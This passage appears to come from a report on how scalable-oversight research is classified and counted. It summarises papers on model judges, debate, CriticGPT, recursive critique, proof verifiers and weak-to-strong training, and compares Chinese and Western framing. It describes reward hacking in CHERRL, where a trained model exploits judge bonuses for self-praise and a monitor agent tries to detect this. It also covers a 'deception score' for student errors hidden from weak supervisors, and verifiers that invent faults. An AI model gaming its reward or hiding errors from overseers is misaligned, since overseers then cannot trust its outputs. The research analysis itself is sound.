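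Two years later, Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, worked on the harder problem of scoring answers where no clear standard exists. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the answers by those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, the researchers sampled many critiques and discarded those whose scores disagreed with the known label. In the second, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise.

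The 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across a set of reward-model benchmarks. This rose to 71.0 when the researchers added up scores from 32 attempts, and to 72.8 when another reward model first filtered out the poorer attempts. GPT-4o averaged 71.3. A Bradley–Terry model that the team trained from the same base averaged 68.6, but it did better on answers whose correctness can be checked, scoring 66.7 against 63.2 for the best version of DeepSeek-GRM.

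The abstract and introduction present the work as a way to make language models perform better. Oversight comes up in the ethics statement, which describes the method as a way "to scale human oversight more efficiently and effectively". This is a real example of the kind of sentence added to the invented Hangzhou paper. The experiments tested whether DeepSeek-GRM could pick the best answer from a fixed set. Liu and colleagues left its use in live reinforcement learning to future work, so their results do not show whether a model trained on its scores would learn to exploit them.

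*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is a close Western counterpart. It trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges that reason before choosing between two answers, using 22,000 synthetic pairs and no human preference labels. For chat prompts, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request. For mathematics, the worse answer reached the wrong result. To reduce position bias, the researchers gave an extra reward only when the judge chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

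The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 69.6 on a benchmark where DeepSeek-GRM, which is less than half its size, scored 62.2, or 65.2 with 32 attempts and filtering. J1's abstract opens with the claim that the quality of evaluation holds back AI progress, and neither the abstract nor the introduction states a safety aim. One of the benchmarks includes safety, but only as one of the subjects on which J1 grades answers.

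J1 and DeepSeek-GRM use similar methods. The sentence about human oversight is in DeepSeek-GRM, the Chinese paper, and there is no equivalent in the abstract or introduction of J1, the Western paper. One pair of papers cannot show how Chinese or Western researchers usually write, but this pair does not fit the conjecture that Chinese groups, rather than Western ones, leave such sentences out.

### Judges chosen for their faults

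*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger models could help a weak judge reach the right answer. The judges ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the main model doing the arguing. The test covered nine tasks, each with 128 two-choice questions. In three of the tasks, only the arguing models could read the article that the question was about. In the others, the judge and the arguing models had the same information, so any gap between them was in ability.

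Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, produced more accurate verdicts on every task than a single model arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge could not read the article but brought little or no benefit on the other tasks. When a single model chose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas debate made wrong choices less convincing.

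Kenton and colleagues study how accurate a weak judge can be, which they say distinguishes their work from most research on debate between models and on model judges. They consider experiments in which the judge and debaters are the same model more relevant to self-improvement than to oversight. Their study used language models in place of human judges throughout, so it did not measure how much the methods help people.

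*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies strong judges with a known flaw. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen and Xi'an Jiaotong University, built a training environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. They date the start of reward hacking to the point where the total has diverged from the first judge's score and the feature has spread among high-scoring answers.

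The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on health questions, with four kinds of bias in each. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. On instruction following, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 of training, but began exploiting a bonus for self-praise only at step 478. The researchers link the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early on, since a model learning to give good answers also picks up features that tend to accompany them.

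Hacking also lowered performance on a separate test of instruction following. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The team then built an agent that reads the training logs, without access to the separate scores, and estimates when hacking began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed hacking in three of the six runs.

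CHERRL's experiments test exploitation of model judges, and an agent that detects it could help people supervise training. The judges have 27 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model they grade, so the experiments do not test a weak overseer. Wang and colleagues mostly describe the harm as training that fails to improve the model, but reward hacking is an established safety problem. Amodei and colleagues listed it separately from scalable oversight in 2016, so a paper on reward hacking can have a safety aim without being about oversight.

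### The five papers under the four rules

| Paper | Term | Aim | Setting | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (JudgeLM, China) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (DeepSeek-GRM, China) | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (CHERRL, China) | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (weak judges, 2024, West) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whitehouse and colleagues (J1, West) | No | No | No | Yes |

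Both "arguable" entries for DeepSeek-GRM are based on its ethics statement. The paper meets the term rule if "scale human oversight" is close enough to "scalable oversight", and it meets the aim rule if a clause in an ethics statement can express an aim. CHERRL meets the aim rule if preventing reward hacking counts as a safety aim even when the authors stress the loss of performance.

The setting column depends on how strictly one reads the rule, which admits any overseer that is "unable to check the answer directly". Read literally, the rule covers nearly every reward model, because reward models do not normally see a reference answer. A paper can also meet the condition of a weaker overseer without setting out to study it. In one of the five benchmarks Whitehouse and colleagues used for J1, the 8-billion-parameter version graded pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model,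 and chose correctly in both orders only 42% of the time. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, set out in 2024 to study weak judges assessing strong models.

The table uses a stricter reading of the setting rule, under which the overseer must lack some skill or information that the supervised system has, and the main experiment must depend on that difference. The invented Hangzhou paper still passes, because its small critic guides a model ten times its size. Under the literal reading, J1 would also pass, and DeepSeek-GRM probably would. The setting rule would then count almost the same papers as the technique rule for this kind of research.

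### Is all reward modelling oversight?

There is a serious argument for counting all of these papers. Suppose people compare 50,000 pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices then scores 5 million answers that nobody will read. Without the reward model, those answers would get no supervision. This is a clear example of scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, which was about reducing the need for human checks.

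The argument is much weaker for tasks that people cannot reliably judge, because a reward model learns labellers' mistakes as well as their good judgement. Suppose labellers cannot tell which of two answers is correct, and 60% of the time they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Bradley–Terry training would score the wrong answer about 0.41 points higher, the difference at which the formula gives 60%. More labels of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. A model trained to maximise the score would then learn to give the confident wrong answer whenever it could, even though labellers preferred it only 60% of the time.

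Reward models and model judges can also learn from sources other than human judgement. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and J1 was trained on synthetic pairs, partly to avoid the cost of human labels. Some of DeepSeek-GRM's training pairs came from mathematics problems where a program could identify the correct answer.

The usual objection to the argument is that most post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product) would then count as oversight. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the use of reward models throughout post-training, for instruction following and reasoning as well as safety. It also mentions simpler methods, often better in practice, that train the language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These methods also extend a limited number of human choices to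 answers nobody reads, so by the same argument they would count as oversight too.

This wide category cannot be used to measure a gap in scalable oversight, because it counts a cheap chatbot grader and a test of weak judges as the same kind of contribution. It might still suit someone asking how far AI developers rely on delegated judgement.

Kenton and colleagues expect that training on an AI judge's verdicts could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers, and they consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next. If that happens, ordinary product development will often involve a weaker judge supervising a stronger model. Papers describing this work could then pass even the strict setting rule, whether or not safety motivated it.

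## Self-critique and weak-to-strong supervision

Model judges produce a score or a preference, while critiques name specific faults in an answer so that a person can check them or a model can repair them.

### The critique loop

In this loop, a model writes an answer, and then the same model or a second one lists the answer's faults. Next, either a model uses the list to revise the answer or an overseer uses it to reach a verdict.

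*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that opens files only inside the folder /safedir. The model's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", and the critic objects that a similarly named folder would pass the check. For example, the path /safedir-old/passwords.txt starts with "/safedir".

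If this comment goes back to the model, the model can rewrite the check and the user gets safer code. If it goes to a reviewer who had overlooked the problem, she can give the code a lower rating, and training on her ratings will discourage the mistake.

McAleese and colleagues draw the same distinction. Self-correction research uses critiques to improve the final answer, while scalable oversight research tries to help human judges assess answers better. They add that self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model receives extra information while correcting than when it only rereads its own work.

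A self-correction experiment measures how often the revised answers are right, while an oversight experiment has to measure how often the overseer is right, with and without critiques. A critic could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, for example by repairing many routine mistakes that any reviewer would have noticed while missing the subtle ones.

### CriticGPT, the reference case

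McAleese and colleagues on OpenAI's superalignment team trained a critic, CriticGPT, from the same starting model as the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed, so their experiment came close to self-critique. It is still a useful standard for oversight experiments on critique.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded convincing. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked for ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They trained a reward model on the rankings, and then trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

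CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

In the test that matters more for oversight, contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft they could cut, edit or extend. They wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so they mainly helped by removing imaginary bugs.

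The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because only the 24% figure excludes answers in which the critic found no problem.

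McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the ratings of assisted contractors is better or safer, because they considered that experiment too expensive. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. The code was short and included no multi-file projects. Still, the paper passes all four rules, since it uses the field's vocabulary, states an oversight aim, trains critics, and tests overseers who miss many of the bugs.

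### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) is the study of critiques of critiques that Concordia AI listed under scalable oversight. Oversight research commonly assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Critiques also have to be produced, so checking a critique may be easier than writing one, and checking a critique of that critique may be easier still.

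In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked through five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first stage, they answered the questions themselves. At the second, they read two other people's answers, with the reasoning, and decided which option was right. At the third, they also read two critiques of those answers before deciding.

The third stage uses more labour in total, because several people have already worked on each question. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes of about equal effort at the earlier stages. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the better of those votes in the last column.

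| Examination | Answering | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every stage in every examination, which supports the hypothesis, but most of the advantage disappears in the comparison with voting. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so in four of the examinations judging critiques beat the best vote by at most one question, and in mathematics by two or three. The researchers added another level of critique in English and mathematics, where it beat voting by about 4 and 3 points respectively.

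The second experiment is closer to oversight, because the participants judged a model that was better at the task than they were. On hard mathematics questions, they scored 43.8% alone, while the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 63.3%. After reading the model's answers, they reached 68.8%. Adding its critiques of those answers raised their score to 70.3%, but adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 65.6%. On an English test, they scored 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9% at the same three stages, while the model alone scored 65.6%.

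People were therefore slightly better at judging than the model was at answering, even though they were far worse than the model at answering. The benefit of each further level of critique is much less certain, because it helped in one test and hurt in the other.

In the third experiment, models did all the judging, with poor results. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read one right and one wrong answer, it chose the right option 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it rejected both only 1.1% of the time.

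### A proof checker trained for mathematics

Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults, and score it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it fails.

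Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it made up the faults it listed. CriticGPT makes the same kind of error when it reports bugs that don't exist.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these quality ratings, so the increase could partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

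The researchers next trained a proof generator, which has to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward, for output in the correct format, is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high when the model's own score matches the verifier's and its analysis is sound. If a proof is worthless, a model that rates it perfect receives 0, while one that accurately explains the faults receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so identifying errors raises the reward, but fixing them raises it much more.

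This training was needed because an earlier generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. A model's ability to improve its work using outside criticism is therefore poor evidence that it can supervise itself.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score those faults supported, and a proof with none received a 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

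For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

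### Which is closer to an oversight experiment?

The study by Wen and colleagues is closer to weak-to-strong supervision, because it measured how well people supervise a model that outperforms them. DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, was not weaker than the generator. DeepSeek started each generator from the latest verifier and used one model for both jobs in the finished system. Experts could also judge the proofs themselves, and they supplied the first labels and graded the results.

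Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model in training learns to exploit its overseer. They trained no model on their participants' judgements, so their results show only how well people judge answers that were not optimised to please them. Shao and colleagues did train a generator against a verifier, and tried to keep the verifier ahead as the generator improved.

An oversight version of the DeepSeek experiment would use a smaller verifier and have experts count how many wrong proofs the verifier accepted as training went on. Kenton and colleagues came close to this in their 2026 debate study, where they trained models on a weaker judge's verdicts with and without a critic.

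Shao and colleagues also found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, which is close to the first hypothesis in the other Chinese paper, by Wen and colleagues. Shao and colleagues needed this finding to label proofs efficiently, and they state no safety aim. Someone who searched only for papers on scalable oversight would miss this evidence, even though it matters for oversight.

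Like *DeepSeekMath-V2*, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) is a Chinese paper about checking mathematics. It had state funding. Its impact statement gives advancing machine learning as the goal and singles out no consequences for society.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Critique is meant to improve the overseer's judgement, whereas weak-to-strong generalization leaves the overseer unchanged and relies on the stronger model to learn more than the overseer could teach it.

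Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling.

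A student trained on faulty labels might copy the faults, but the researchers expected a large model to have already learned most of what it needed for the task from its general training on text. In that case, the weak labels only have to show it which task to do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student it trained scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

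PGR leaves out the size of the gap. Scores of 79%, 79.5% and 80% also give a PGR of 0.5, although the student gained only half a percentage point. PGR also treats all mistakes alike, so a student with a high PGR could still fail on the few questions that matter most for safety.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does, PGR was usually about 0.1. At that level, if the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, the student would score only 62%.

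Two changes helped on some tasks. The first rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. The second was bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a slightly stronger model, which then trains an even stronger one. This improved results in chess but did little for language questions and nothing for reward models.

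Burns and colleagues point out that the analogy with people supervising superhuman AI is imperfect. Their student models had already learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text may exist for superhuman tasks. Human mistakes may also be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for these students. Both differences could make the results too optimistic.

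*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical reasons for some of these patterns. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had seen accuracy rise and then fall during such training when the gap between the two models was large. Their hardest case was reward models, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* was still studying in 2026.

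Whether this work counts as scalable oversight depends on the definition. Burns and colleagues contrast their approach with scalable oversight, which they describe as improving people's ability to supervise. Their approach fits the broader definition used here because it is a way to supervise models on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. A count based on the narrower definition would exclude most of the Chinese papers discussed below.

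### Chinese follow-ups

#### Looking for hidden mistakes

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Renmin University of China and Tencent's WeChat studied which mistakes a weakly supervised student makes. They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, then repeated the training with a conflicting goal. In one version, the student earned a reward for harmful choices whenever it already leaned towards them. In another, it also trained on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

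The conflict made the student miss some questions it would otherwise have got right. Yang, Shen and colleagues define a deception score as the share of these new mistakes on questions that the strong model "knows" and the weak one does not. A model knows a question if its confidence in the right answer exceeds a threshold, normally 75%. If 60 of 200 new mistakes are on such questions, the score is 0.3. Those 60 are the worrying ones because the supervisor cannot recognise them.

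Mistakes of this kind appeared in almost all the experiments. The deception score rose as the gap between the two models widened, and bootstrapping through an intermediate model only partly reduced it.

"Deception" is a strong word for this result. The score measures where the student's mistakes fall, and a student could make mistakes there without any tendency to hide them. A wider gap also leaves more questions that only the strong model can answer, so more mistakes would fall there by chance. The experiment is still about oversight, because mistakes the supervisor cannot see are a problem whatever their cause.

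#### Improving reasoning

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used almost the same arrangement for a different purpose. They wanted to improve Llama 2 70B's mathematics using answers from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They found that training on all the weak model's answers worked poorly for complex reasoning. Their affiliations are Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab.

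Their method has two stages. First, the strong model attempts each problem after seeing four of the weak model's solutions as examples. The researchers keep the problems on which both models reach the same final answer, since agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, and train the strong model on those solutions. In the second stage, the improved model learns to prefer answers it is confident in over the weak model's probable mistakes.

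In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15, while the strong model reached the correct answer, 25, in two different ways. Pairs of wrong and right answers like these teach the strong model to avoid its supervisor's error.

With the 2-billion-parameter supervisor, Yang, Ma and Liu report a 27-point improvement on school mathematics problems from the first stage and another 8.5 points from the second. On some harder problems, the student did better than the same model trained on correct solutions, which put its PGR above 1. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the score of the model trained on correct solutions.

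The paper opens with the difficulty of supervising models that exceed human abilities, but its abstract ends with the hope of enhancing "AI reasoning powers". The experiment fits both descriptions because the researchers withheld the correct answers from the strong model during training, as an oversight experiment requires, but mainly measured how much its mathematics improved.

#### Correcting the stronger model's answers

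Peking University's *Aligner* (2024) uses a second model to correct answers rather than to supply training labels. It appears to be the work that Concordia AI called "weak-to-strong correction" in its 2024 slide on early attempts at scalable oversight.

*Stream Aligner* (2025), a successor to *Aligner*, corrects the main model's output one sentence at a time instead of correcting the whole answer. Its corrector trains on pairs of rejected and preferred sentences and learns to turn the rejected one into the preferred one. It copies each sentence from the main model if it is good and rewrites it if it is not, and the main model then continues from the corrected text. Working by sentence is meant to make the task manageable for a less capable corrector.

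This is correction rather than oversight under McAleese and colleagues' distinction, because nobody becomes better at judging the main model. But Concordia's description is also reasonable, because the corrector controls what reaches the user. The instructions for evaluating *Aligner* have a judge compare answers for usefulness and ignore safety, so at least part of the evaluation concerned ordinary product quality.

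#### Combining debate with weak labels

The DAMO Academy paper from January 2025 combines help for the overseer with weak-to-strong training. The weak model learns from a debate before it supervises the strong one. Concordia AI notes that the method is particularly helpful when a group of small models supervises. The paper clearly counts as oversight research under both the narrow and the broad definition.

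### The older meaning of "weak supervision"

Machine-learning researchers used the phrase "weak supervision" long before anyone applied it to superhuman AI. In the older sense, it means training on cheap but unreliable labels. In programmatic weak supervision, for example, people write rules that label data automatically. A shop might label every review containing "refund" as a complaint and every five-star review as praise.

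These weak labels save work, but a person could correctly label any of the reviews by reading it, and the model does not have to be more capable than its supervisors. This kind of weak supervision therefore falls outside scalable oversight as defined here.

The mistakes also tend to differ. Suppose three rules each label 80% of reviews correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right for about 90% of reviews. If all three fail on the same sarcastic reviews, the vote stays at 80%. A weak model's mistakes are more like the second case, because they cluster on questions that are too hard for it. Burns and colleagues say that such errors are much harder to deal with than random ones. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a further difficulty with language models, whose errors may affect a single word, a passage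 or the whole response.

The two senses overlap. Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning a special type of weakly supervised learning, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) cites several works on programmatic labelling. Some authors reverse the newer term. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes weak-to-strong generalization as a weaker learner improving with imperfect supervision from a stronger source, whereas Burns and colleagues use the term for supervision from a weaker source.

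It is better for the technique rule to count weak supervision only where the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. The term can also mean training on noisy labels, and a rule that covered both meanings would include decades of that work. A search for the term will also return many irrelevant papers.

### The papers under the four rules

The table uses this narrower version of the technique rule, and the stricter reading of the setting rule from the previous section.

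| Paper | Term | Aim | Setting | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues (CriticGPT, West) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues (weak-to-strong generalization, West) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues (recursive critique, China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang, Shen and colleagues (deception score, China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DAMO Academy (debate and weak labels, China) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
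| Yang, Ma and Liu (reasoning, China) | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| *Aligner* (correction, China) | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues (DeepSeekMath-V2, China) | No | No | No | Yes |

Whether *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* counts as scalable oversight research under the term rule depends on which terms the rule accepts. Its abstract and introduction contain neither "scalable oversight" nor "superalignment", but "weak-to-strong" is itself a phrase from the field. The same question arises for *Aligner* if "weak-to-strong correction" is a fair name for it.

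*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* passes the aim rule if its opening remarks about supervising superhuman models count, but not if the aim must be what its experiments mainly pursue. The result for *Aligner* depends on whether making today's chatbots give safer answers counts as a safety aim under the rule.

Weak-to-strong training papers meet the setting rule almost automatically, because a weaker supervisor is part of the method. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish studies of hidden failures from studies that aim for higher mathematics scores. It is more selective among critique papers. It includes the paper by Wen and colleagues but excludes DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's verifier is as capable as the model it checks. Read literally, the rule would include DeepSeek's paper too, because the verifier sees no reference solution.

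All three papers on which the rules disagree are Chinese, but this is a result of which papers were chosen. The two Western papers are landmarks of the field, written by OpenAI's superalignment team. McAleese and colleagues cite papers that use self-correction to improve a model's answers, and the rules would probably disagree on some of those in the same way as they do on DeepSeek's.

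## Capability framing and safety framing

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek presented their proof checker as a way to improve a model's mathematics. If they had presented it as a way to supervise a model whose proofs few people can follow, the paper could have counted under both the term rule and the aim rule.

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study that criticised scalable oversight as capabilities work, has two versions whose abstracts open differently. The preprint's abstract begins with the growing interest in AI safety as systems become more powerful. The abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, begins with the close link between benchmark scores and model scale. Both versions have "AI Safety" in the title, so a title search would find both, but someone sorting papers by the first sentence of the abstract might put them in different fields.

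### One experiment written up twice

The invented Hangzhou paper, in which a small critic comments on a larger model's code, could also appear in two forms.

| Part of the paper | Capability version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Small Critics for Better Code Generation | Can Small Critics Supervise Larger Coding Models? |
| Abstract | Comments from a critic raise the success rate from 52% to 60% | A critic a tenth of the coder's size corrects some of its errors, raising the success rate from 52% to 60% |
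| Introduction | Faulty code wastes programmers' time | People will need to supervise models that write better code than they do |
| Evaluation | Success rate, compared with rival critics | Success rate, and how often the critic approves faulty code |

In the first three rows, the capability and safety versions differ only in wording. In the last row, the safety version needs an extra measurement, so framing can also affect what researchers find out. The evaluation is therefore the hardest part of a paper to relabel, but reading it requires the full text.

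The result can also depend on which parts of a paper a classifier reads. A classifier limited to titles and abstracts would miss the remarks about supervision in the introduction to *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* and in DeepSeek-GRM's ethics statement.

### ETO's rule on benchmark gains

As a rule of thumb, ETO considers an article less likely to count as AI safety research if it relies mainly on improved benchmark scores to show the work's value. ETO also says that an article on making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general probably wouldn't count, even though accuracy has some relevance to robustness.

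Some rule of this kind is necessary because ETO defines safety partly as getting systems to do their intended job. Almost any improvement in accuracy helps with that, so without a limit, much of machine learning would count as safety research.

The rule affects ETO's published figures only indirectly. After CSET staff had labelled a sample of articles, ETO wrote simple labelling functions based on keywords and other clues such as publication year. It kept the functions with a precision of at least 74%, used them to label a larger set of articles, and trained its classifier on that set, a method known as weak supervision in the older sense of the term. The classifier could therefore have learned the benchmark rule only to the extent that the labelling functions reflected it.

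ETO explains its definition without specifying which parts of an article the classifier uses. It probably uses titles and abstracts, since ETO's second report required both to be in English. If so, the classifier is more likely to exclude an oversight experiment if its abstract is full of benchmark scores.

#### How the rule could create a gap

Suppose two countries each publish 100 papers with equally relevant oversight experiments. Authors in country A frame 30 of their papers mainly as benchmark gains, and authors in country B frame 60 that way. A classifier accepts 90% of the papers framed as safety research and 20% of those framed as benchmark gains.

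| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-framed papers counted | 63 of 70 | 36 of 40 |
| Benchmark-framed papers counted | 6 of 30 | 12 of 60 |
| Total counted | 69 | 48 |

Country A appears to be ahead by 44%, although the two countries did the same amount of oversight research. The percentages are invented, and ETO has not published acceptance rates for the two kinds of framing. The distortion also requires the countries to frame their papers differently. If authors in both had presented 60 papers as benchmark gains, both totals would have been too low, but the comparison would have been fair.

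#### Whether Chinese authors do this more often

No published study appears to have tested whether Chinese authors present oversight methods as performance gains more often than Western authors do. ETO's figures can't show whether they do, because a low Chinese count could result from less safety research or from different framing.

The papers covered so far give the hypothesis mixed support. DeepSeekMath-V2 fits it, since it states no safety aim. But Meta's J1, a Western paper, is framed the same way, and the Chinese studies of recursive critique and weak-to-strong "deception" do state their oversight aims. None of these papers came from a random sample.

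A fair test would match papers by technique and year, hide author names and affiliations, and ask readers to label the framing. With 100 papers from each side, chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference as large as the hypothetical 30% versus 60%, but it could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points.

### Grounds for calling work safety or capability

#### The stated aim

Authors usually know why they did an experiment, and two readers who classify a paper by its stated aim can examine the same passage. A group that presents its work as oversight also invites other oversight researchers to use and criticise it, so stated aims are relevant to whether Chinese researchers take part in the field.

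But an aim is easy to state. *Safetywashing* describes "safety by association", in which work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety research by default, even if a new author list and some rewording would turn it into an ordinary capabilities paper. Counting by stated aim would also produce the opposite error, because it would leave out DeepSeekMath-V2.

ETO's requirement that safety be an article's main subject reduces the first problem, but does nothing for useful work whose authors never mention safety.

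#### The content of the experiment

Classifying papers by content avoids both errors, because the critic in the Hangzhou paper is a tenth of the coder's size in either version. Content is also the best basis for finding out what evidence a country has produced, since other researchers can reuse a result whatever its original aim.

The objection is that content may not be enough to classify papers on a dual-use technique such as weak-to-strong training, where very different aims can lead to almost the same experiment. Classifying by content also works poorly for papers without experiments, such as a theoretical argument about when a person should step in. It also takes a lot of work, because readers have to go through the methods and agree on how much weaker the overseer must be.

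#### The effect on safety relative to capability

*Safetywashing* proposes reserving the safety label for differential progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond those that come with more capable models, because neither a paper's aim nor its experimental design guarantees that its method makes AI safer. Under this rule, relabelling a paper would not change its classification, and a method that made such progress would count even if its paper never mentioned safety.

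Few papers report what this test requires. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on risks from advanced models, comes close for one method. It reports that a defence against manipulation cut a measure of shifted opinions by up to 62% without reducing general capabilities. More often, researchers measure only one side. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes 24 of 40 benchmarks for the behaviour of AI agents as "safety-only".

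Oversight methods are especially hard to classify by effect. In the 2026 debate study by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic reduced reward hacking and also raised peak accuracy in mathematics by about two points. Classifying the study by effect would mean weighing one gain against the other. The main benefit may also come from supervising future systems, which nobody can measure yet.

### What Safetywashing measured

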